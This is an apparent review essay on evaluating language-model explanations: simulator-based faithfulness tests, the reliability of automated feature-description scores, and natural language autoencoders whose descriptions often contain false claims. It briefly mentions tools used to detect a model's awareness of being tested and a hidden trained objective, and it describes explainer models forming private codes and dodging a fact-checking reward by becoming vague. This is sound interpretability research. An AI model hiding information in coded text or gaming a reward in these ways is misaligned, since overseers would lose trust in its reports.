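*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on recent language models. It presents an alternative to tests that add a misleading hint and check whether the rationale mentions it. Newer models are less easily swayed by hints, so those tests catch fewer failures even if the explanations are no more faithful. The paper's test is based on the assumption that a faithful explanation should help readers better predict the model's answers to similar questions.

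The test uses 7,000 pairs of real records, 1,000 from each of seven public datasets. The two records in a pair differ in at most two attributes. Each record is turned into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. One dataset consists of moral dilemmas in which a car must either swerve or go straight on, and the choice determines whom it hits. Using real records avoids the medically inconsistent patients that some earlier methods produced by editing descriptions automatically.

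Eighteen target models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, four of which were also targets, acted as simulators. In both conditions, the simulators saw the original question, the target's answer to it and the new question, but they saw the explanation in only one.

The explanations improved the simulators' accuracy for all 18 targets. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, the simulators' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 34.7%. The smallest target, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain. Size mattered less among the stronger models, and Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain of all.

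Some explanations failed badly, which the averages don't show. The normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several small models' explanations made the predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, though its explanation would have led a reader to predict that it would let the car continue.

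Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and the other models they list fell in between. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers cases in which the simulators would have been wrong even without the explanation.

A target that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the targets repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal simulator that always predicted the target's most common answer. This simulator would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with the actual 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the actual 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore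 account for only part of the shortfall.

The user-facing explanations were more useful than the models' chains of thought, at least for the Qwen 3 family, possibly because they were shorter. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, which may have made the relevant reasons harder for a simulator to find in the chains of thought.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain anything that only the target could have supplied. They replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the target's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. They conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outside observer cannot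 get from the models' inputs and outputs.

The difference is consistent, but it could arise without a model inspecting its own computation. Suppose one model has learned that short tenure is the best sign that an employee will leave, while another has learned to rely mainly on salary. Each will tend to mention that factor in its explanations and answer in line with it, even without access to how it reached the answer. Its own explanation would still predict its behaviour better than the other model's. In one of the paper's examples, which looks much like this, GPT-5.2 stresses an employee's short tenure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stresses low salary and other factors, and the two models disagree once the tenure and education change.

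### When the simulator does not need the explanation

A simulator may do well because it can solve the target's task by itself. The history of *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a method for scoring concept-based explanations of text classifiers, shows how much this can matter. These explanations identify directions in the classifier's activations, describe each one in a few words, and give its importance for each class.

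In a ConSim experiment, the simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then studies 20 texts with the target model's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction. Finally, it predicts the target's output on 20 new texts, without explanations, since an explanation of a new prediction would reveal that prediction. The score is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the target's. The target has misclassified half of the texts overall, so a simulator that classifies every text correctly should score about 50%.

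Using a model as the simulator is cheaper than running studies with people. The original experiments used GPT-4o-mini and covered 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7. They ranked methods for extracting concepts fairly consistently, with non-negative matrix factorisation at the top. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than no explanation.

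*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), a replication led by the same researcher, casts doubt on what such rankings mean. The replication recovered the broad order of the methods, then extended the test to attributions and rationales, using six datasets and four simulators. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and class names, without any explanations or examples of the target's behaviour.

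A score of 0.7 is higher than it looks, because half of the test cases were errors by the target. A simulator that always predicted the true label would have scored 0.5, so one that scored 0.7 must have matched at least 40% of the target's errors. The simulators were apparently classifying the texts themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the target.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, every simulator matched the true labels more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. But the simulators could not predict when the target would misjudge a review, and their agreement with it was between 45% and 53% under every form of prompt, no better than chance.

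Adding explanations changed the scores little. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised the score by one to three points, and rationales gave no reliable improvement. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, explanations lowered the score. The quality of the concepts seemed to make surprisingly little difference. Two methods both scored 0.712 on a task that involved using biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One described a concept relevant to dentists as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while the other produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and marked it as counting against the dentist class.

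These results may mean that the explanations contain little the simulator did not already know, or that the simulator ignores useful information because classifying the text directly is easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second reading but do not claim to have established it. In support, they note that the clearest gains came from the hardest task, distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had more to learn from the examples and explanations in that task.

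*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which reuses the normalised gain, instructs its simulator to predict the other AI's behaviour and not to answer the question itself. This instruction is sensible but may not be enough to solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues told their simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even where the simulators would have answered differently, the scores generally fell.

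ConSim replaces class names such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the simulator can't answer by classifying the text in the usual way. It has to infer what each label stands for from the examples and explanations.

Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can simply reveal what the labels mean. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, which explains a prediction of "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". It scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation when the class names were visible. With the names hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them, a sparse autoencoder, and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

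The empty explanation scored highest because it reveals what the hidden labels stand for, although it contains nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, since "teeth" reveals "dentist" almost as well as the word itself. Some of the real methods' success with hidden names may also have come from revealing the labels.

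Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases that the target gets wrong, since those are where its behaviour differs from simply doing the task well. They also suggest that evaluators choose new or difficult tasks and include an empty explanation like theirs as a baseline. If the empty explanation ranks first, the ranking is probably measuring leakage. Finally, they advise using several simulators, favouring the more capable ones, reporting each separately, and running enough repetitions to show how large a difference is as well as whether it is significant.

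### How far the criticism reaches

The replication used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, on tasks that were probably in their training data. Its findings may not hold for the much stronger models now available. Still, the study by Mayne and colleagues shares some features with the replication. Its questions come from well-known public datasets, the possible answers have obvious meanings, and the simulators were right between 64% and 75% of the time before they saw any explanation.

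Its main result holds up fairly well against the first criticism, because the gain subtracts whatever a simulator can predict unaided, so a simulator that ignored the explanations would show no gain beyond random variation. The second criticism does not apply directly, since nobody hid the names of the answers. But it illustrates a more general possibility, that a text can improve predictions without reporting the target's reasons, and the February results show some signs of this.

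Without explanations, the simulators too often predicted that the target would change its answer between two nearly identical cases when it did not. Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 38.8% of such cases without the explanation and 20.4% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the simulators, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. An explanation might correct this error legitimately, by showing that the altered attribute was unimportant to the target. But a confident explanation of the original answer might also make a simulator less likely to predict a change, regardless of the reasons given.

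The gain also depends on the simulator. It was between 10.9 and 11.9 percentage points for the three weaker simulators but only about 5 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, partly because the better simulators had less room to improve. Even after normalising, their gains were smaller, at roughly 23 or 24% compared with 33 to 36% for the others. Because a gain reflects both the explanation and the simulator, gains from studies with different simulators are not comparable.

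The choice of baseline also affects how models rank. In a separate analysis of the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the full information with a baseline in which the simulator saw only the new question. All the gains were still positive, but the smallest model, which had done worst before, now did best. It gives almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one of its answers helps the simulator a lot even without an explanation.

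The most telling result is that borrowed explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain from the targets' own explanations, so most of the measured benefit was available from a model with no access to the target's internals. The targets' explanations could still be faithful, because two models that give the same answer may well have the same reasons. The study is good evidence that explanations help to predict these models, but much weaker evidence that they describe how the models reached their answers.

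As with AXE, even an explanation with a perfect score could cite the wrong attribute. When income and postcode always go together in the data, an explanation that cites the wrong one predicts just as well. Pairs that differ in only one or two attributes help only if the data contain cases where income changes and postcode does not, or the reverse.

### Predicting when an internal feature responds

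A description of an internal feature can also be used to predict when the feature will activate. If a feature "responds to legal language", its activation should be high on a contract and low on a recipe. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored explanations automatically by testing such predictions. They used GPT-4 to explain the individual neurons of the much older GPT-2. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and acknowledged that the explanations were imperfect.

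One language model, the explainer, is given passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. A second, the simulator, is given the description and other text, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

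In an example from the research group EleutherAI, a feature responds to the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers uses that leave the feature inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it omits "won't". According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring is biased towards recall: it favours descriptions that cover most of the activating text, even if they also cover other text.

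The choice of test passages can produce such a bias. Suppose an evaluator tests the two descriptions only on passages where the feature responds. The passages contain 100 tokens in total, with three cases of "don't stop", two of "won't stop" and no other use of "stop". If the feature's activation is 1 on those five uses of "stop" and 0 elsewhere, the broad description predicts it perfectly and scores 1. The narrow one misses two of the five and scores 0.77. The evaluator would have to include a sentence such as "the bus stop was empty" to expose the broad description's fault.

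Simulation is also expensive, because the second model has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five cheaper ways to score descriptions, and two of them, detection and fuzzing, have become common. A fourth score, purity, came later. All four use a second model but ask it for different things:

- For simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the feature will respond, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations.
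- For detection, it reads whole passages and decides which ones should activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen activating passage above a non-activating one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
- For fuzzing, it reads passages in which certain tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The evaluator has marked the right tokens in some passages and the wrong ones in others. Guessing again gives 0.5.
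- For purity, it labels each passage according to whether the described concept is present, and the evaluator discards the doubtful cases. The evaluator then ranks the remaining passages by the feature's actual activation. The score is high if the passages that contain the concept come first.

For example, suppose only two passages contain the concept, and they rank first and third by activation strength. The fraction of passages with the concept is 1/1 when counting only the top passage and 2/3 when counting the top three. Purity is the average of these two fractions, about 0.83.

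### How much the scores depend on chance

Researchers use these scores to decide which tools find the most understandable features. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders come in several designs, or architectures. Higher scores for one architecture's features don't necessarily mean that the architecture is better.

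In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined whether the scores are stable enough for this. They studied two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random choice of example passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of a description, without changing its meaning. They also compared three architectures with everything else fixed.

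Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects lasting differences, such as one feature being easier to describe than another. The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the evaluator repeats the test under different conditions. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, so three quarters of the variation comes from differences between features. Psychologists call the same idea test-retest reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor.

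The table gives the ICC for each score, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
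| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation or detection scores, but every score was unreliable when the example passages changed. For simulation and purity, the estimated ICC was slightly below zero, so a feature's score on one random selection of passages didn't help predict its score on another. Changing the kind of text may lower the ICC because a feature really responds differently to computer code and encyclopaedia articles, but the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

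The study also breaks down the variance in scores by source. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. (An appendix gives 50% and 2%, which leads to the same conclusion.) For every score and both models, the four choices about procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the architecture did. Comparisons between papers therefore call for caution, since each research team makes those choices in its own way.

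On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for the five random selections, while the means for the three architectures ranged only from 0.60 to 0.76. Someone who tested one architecture with the third selection and another with the fifth could therefore measure a large difference between them even if none existed.

On Apertus-8B, a different model with different features, the five means were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, almost the same sequence as above. Independent random selections should not match this closely. Something common to both experiments probably made some selections harder for most features, perhaps because the same random seed picked the same positions in each feature's ranked list of passages. If so, an evaluator could avoid part of the problem by using the same positions for every architecture in a comparison.

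That would not make the scores of individual features reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues also took the ten highest-scoring features from each random selection and checked how many appeared in more than one list. For simulation, the lists overlapped no more than expected by chance on either model. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore be picking them almost at random.

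Simulation scores varied even when the descriptions barely changed. One Pythia feature received nearly the same description all five times, some version of "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that the descriptions agree therefore can't replace repeating the test.

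Some of the trouble with simulation may come from how the study ran it. The paper defines the score using a prediction for each token, but its printed prompt has the second model predict one number per text. A correlation based on a few texts will vary more than one based on hundreds of tokens, so the original method might give steadier scores.

Detection was the steadiest of the four scores overall, but its ICC was still poor when the examples or the texts changed. Fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of change, including a change of wording, though it did better than detection under a new choice of examples. Average detection scores also fell in a narrow range, between 0.60 and 0.70 in most conditions. With ten passages of each kind and yes-or-no answers, a score can change only in steps of 0.05. A score of 0.65 could mean that the second model recognised three of the ten activating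 passages and correctly rejected all ten of the others.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that, before comparing architectures, an evaluator should repeat the scoring with several random selections, calculate the ICC, and treat anything below 0.5 as a warning. The overlap between the lists of top features should be at least twice what chance would give. Papers should also report the texts, how the examples were chosen, the number of selections, and the model that wrote the descriptions. Repeating the random selection takes little compute compared with training a new autoencoder.

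The study tested reliability but not validity. Even a perfectly repeatable detection score would show only that a description picks out the passages on which a feature responds, not what the feature contributes to the model's output. Researchers have also obtained convincing explanations from untrained networks.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested both kinds of claim on the GPT-4 descriptions from Bills and colleagues. For the first, it checked whether a neuron responded to all and only the texts that referred to the described concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring had high error rates. For the second, it intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the concept through the model's computation, and found little or no evidence that they did. One of the five techniques in *Automatically Interpreting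 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also uses intervention. It scores a feature by the effects of changing it, and can explain some features that scores based only on activating text miss.

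## Scoring a description by rebuilding the model's internal state from it

An evaluator can test a description of a single feature by collecting passages that activate the feature. This test won't work for a whole activation, which combines many features and belongs to one point in one passage. The evaluator can instead rebuild the activation from its description and measure how much was preserved. Similarly, if an artist who hasn't seen a photograph draws it from someone's description, we can compare the drawing with the photograph without knowing the ideal description.

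Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied this idea to language models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Researchers cannot check an explanation of an activation directly, so they train a second copy of the model to reconstruct the activation from the explanation, as Anthropic describes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. Anthropic has since used the tool to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

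### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model. The verbalizer is the explainer, and turns an activation into text. The reconstructor acts as the auditor, and turns the text back into an activation. A round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads a passage. A program records its activation at one token and one layer (a stage in the network's computation), usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scales it to length 1.
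2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of text.
3. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and outputs its own version of the activation.
4. The program measures the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the loss is

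L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean. For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The formula compares only lists of numbers, not the description's claims, so this score does not mean that 70% of the description is true.

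The same reconstruction error is used to train both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of one activation, receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, and becomes more likely to produce descriptions like them. A penalty for straying too far from its initial writing style helps keep the text readable.

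Plain copies of the target model are a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never been trained on an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs without preparation, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and writes a short account of what a language model would be thinking about at the cut. They then train the verbalizer and reconstructor on pairs of activations and accounts. This stage typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied.

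The method uses no human labels at any stage, but Claude's accounts serve as proxy labels. Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so it has to guess the other model's internal state from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (March 2026), which also scores descriptions by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from them. Its descriptions had similar faults. For a word problem about a girl with some apples, one description used "he" instead of "she" and gave 5, 6 or 10 as guesses for the number of apples.

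### Whether a good reconstruction needs a true description

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly says what the activation does. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect's coat well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up but is wrong about what he did. In their example, a description says that an activation softens bad news and also mentions words like "sorry". The reconstructor may need only the part about those words. If the claim about softening bad news also brings the reconstruction closer to the original, it raises the score whether or not it is true.

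Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the loss requires a description to be true or even readable. They worried that the models might score well without explaining anything. First, the verbalizer could copy out the passage, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. The verbalizer does sometimes quote sentences, but it can't copy everything, because its descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the passages are longer. Second, the two models could develop a code that only the reconstructor can read.

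The researchers tested for such a code by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, as expected when information is lost. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. They provide little evidence about whether the descriptions are true, because a false statement remains false when translated and can still carry the same information to the reconstructor.

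False claims were common in the descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked the ones about the passage against its text. The description of one passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. For the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training.

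The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results for individual passages were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

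Šekrst and Geld read the same result less favourably. They argue that a measure of truth would penalise false claims equally, whether or not they were close to the subject. The reconstructor seems to respond to closeness instead, and true claims do better because they are usually the closest. Šekrst and Geld also argue that if false claims reduced the verbalizer's reward, training should have made them rarer.

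Repetition is a somewhat better guide to accuracy. When the researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and repeated points and give little weight to isolated details. This is sensible, but the verbalizer could also repeat a mistake, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all.

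### Confabulation as the score improves

The rate of false claims may stay flat only in Anthropic's large models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that the descriptions became less reliable as training went on. Their index of unreliability combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing faults, and its correlation with the FVE over training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Both quantities rose during training, so they would correlate whatever the cause. The correlations therefore don't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, and Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

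They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions that could be checked against the passage, 76% to 93% were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a second model given only the descriptions answered questions about the passages with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

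In one example, a description is both false and informative. In the passage, Jonn Hart is a stage name, and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is right that the passage gives someone's real name, but it offers "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, though two of the surnames resemble Grizzell.

Descriptions can also become less useful in some ways while FVE rises. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several tests over 500 training steps on Qwen3-8B. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that training may replace information an auditor would want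 with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

### Starting from false statements

If reconstruction favoured true descriptions strongly enough, training should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing false ones. Two independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026, using Anthropic's code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to identify what the model would be thinking about and then write something related but entirely false.

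Claude invented some details in its accounts. For a notice about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The false accounts were still partly accurate, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, since nobody can check whether it is true of the model's computation.

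| | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False start | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start almost caught up with the normal one on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The normal autoencoder's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. Someone who saw only the final reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, could not have known that one verbalizer made true claims about ten times as often as the other.

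In a companion experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's accounts. The verbalizer learned to repeat it during the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the accounts, mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The added sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes uninformative text quite efficiently, but a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation in a regular way.

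Although nobody would use deliberately false accounts in practice, the experiment is also relevant to the normal method, in which Claude's accounts are guesses about what a model is thinking. If those guesses are systematically wrong, the result gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to correct them.

The researchers offer two hypotheses about how the false descriptions could allow such good reconstruction. One is that a few true elements, above all the correct last word, account for most of it. Two experiments fit this hypothesis. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, removing the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, hurt reconstruction far more than removing the two paragraphs before it. In a quick side experiment, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of Claude's accounts for the warm start, and the resulting autoencoder reached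 an FVE of 0.67.

The other hypothesis is that the false claims relate to the truth in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for passages about Latin American crafts, then a mention of those villages is evidence that the passage is about such crafts. Both hypotheses could be right. One could start to distinguish them by deleting the final paragraph from the false descriptions and seeing how much of the 0.68 remains.

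The study covers one small, fairly old model and uses a small training set. Even its normal autoencoder produced much less truthful descriptions than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The Opus autoencoder made far more true claims but had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another sign that FVE is a poor guide to truth when comparing autoencoders.

### False details that carry information

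*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests how much reconstruction depends on specific claims. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 claims, taken from descriptions by a released Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder, to a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 4.2% by more than 0.02. Paraphrasing a description also did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of a passage and not its particular facts. The 2.1% is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. A similar procedure detected a topic that the activation was known to contain only 28% of the time.

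The results of another experiment seem to conflict with this. An independent researcher working with Qwen 3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe Payment. Over 400 descriptions, this lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Keeping those details but changing the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. On autoencoders released by Anthropic, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. Yet when a language model checked the details against the passages, it judged about 90% of them unsupported.

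The results may be compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time and the other researcher changed all the details together. If a description mentions rabbits five times, changing one mention leaves the other four intact. The film review with two favourable adjectives had the same problem. False details may therefore matter a great deal as a group even when no single one does.

Dingeto found a clearer case of informative falsehoods in small artificial experiments. He generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling slots in templates, so he knew every fact about each one. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a red door" whenever the main character is a doctor. The reconstructor can learn to treat those words as a sign of a doctor,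 and the score will be high even though the story contains no door. In the marketplace scenes, one code used a slot that the target model had not yet read when the activation was recorded, so the activation couldn't have contained the fact given in the description.

Paraphrasing would not expose this kind of code, since "a door painted red" works just as well. Dingeto exposed it by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to help. This useful check requires no labels for individual claims. It is less certain whether large autoencoders also develop such codes, because in the released Qwen autoencoder the missing details seemed mostly to be absent from the activation itself.

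### Changing what the verbalizer is rewarded for

One proposed repair is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. The researcher who swapped the details in the Qwen 3.6-27B descriptions added a second term to the reward:

fact-checking score = names and numbers found in the passage / names and numbers in the description

If the description mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" appears in the passage, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. The verbalizer became more accurate about names and numbers without making reconstruction worse. A panel of ten language-model judges had preferred descriptions written after ordinary reinforcement learning to those written before it only 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The panel preferred descriptions written after training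 with the new reward 83.6% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a single model, and the score counts only exact matches. "Twelve" is scored as wrong if the passage has "12". "Jake" also gets full credit in the sentence "Jake has died" when the passage describes Jake's wedding. Because the score is the share of a description's details that match the passage, a verbalizer could in principle raise it by mentioning a single name copied from the passage and leaving out everything uncertain.

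Bazzani and Mossing ran into a version of this problem with a more flexible reward. They had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the passage and four possible continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The verbalizer trained with the reward avoided this mistake by describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing now apply the reward only in a final 50 steps, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness.

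Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward for reconstruction, because they found that the ordinary reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the reconstructor must guess one direction. If the activation and the guess both have length 1, the squared error is 0 for a correct guess, 4 for the opposite direction and 2 for either of the others, so the average is 2. If the description correctly rules out north and south, the reconstructor guesses east or west. Its error is then equally likely to be 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the correct information.

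Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and asks it to remove the blur. If the blurred arrow seems to point somewhere between north and east, the reconstructor can now use the same description to determine its direction. With this reward, fewer of the checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted, though most still were. The share fell from 83.7% under the ordinary reward to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. Accuracy on questions about the passages changed by less than one percentage point. Predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for two of the three models.

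### Claims about the model's thinking

All these measures of truth compare a description with the passage, which shows what the target model read but not what it did with it. Anthropic likewise notes that invented details are easy to catch by checking the text, while false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Bazzani and Mossing instruct their judge to leave such claims out of the score, so claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing".

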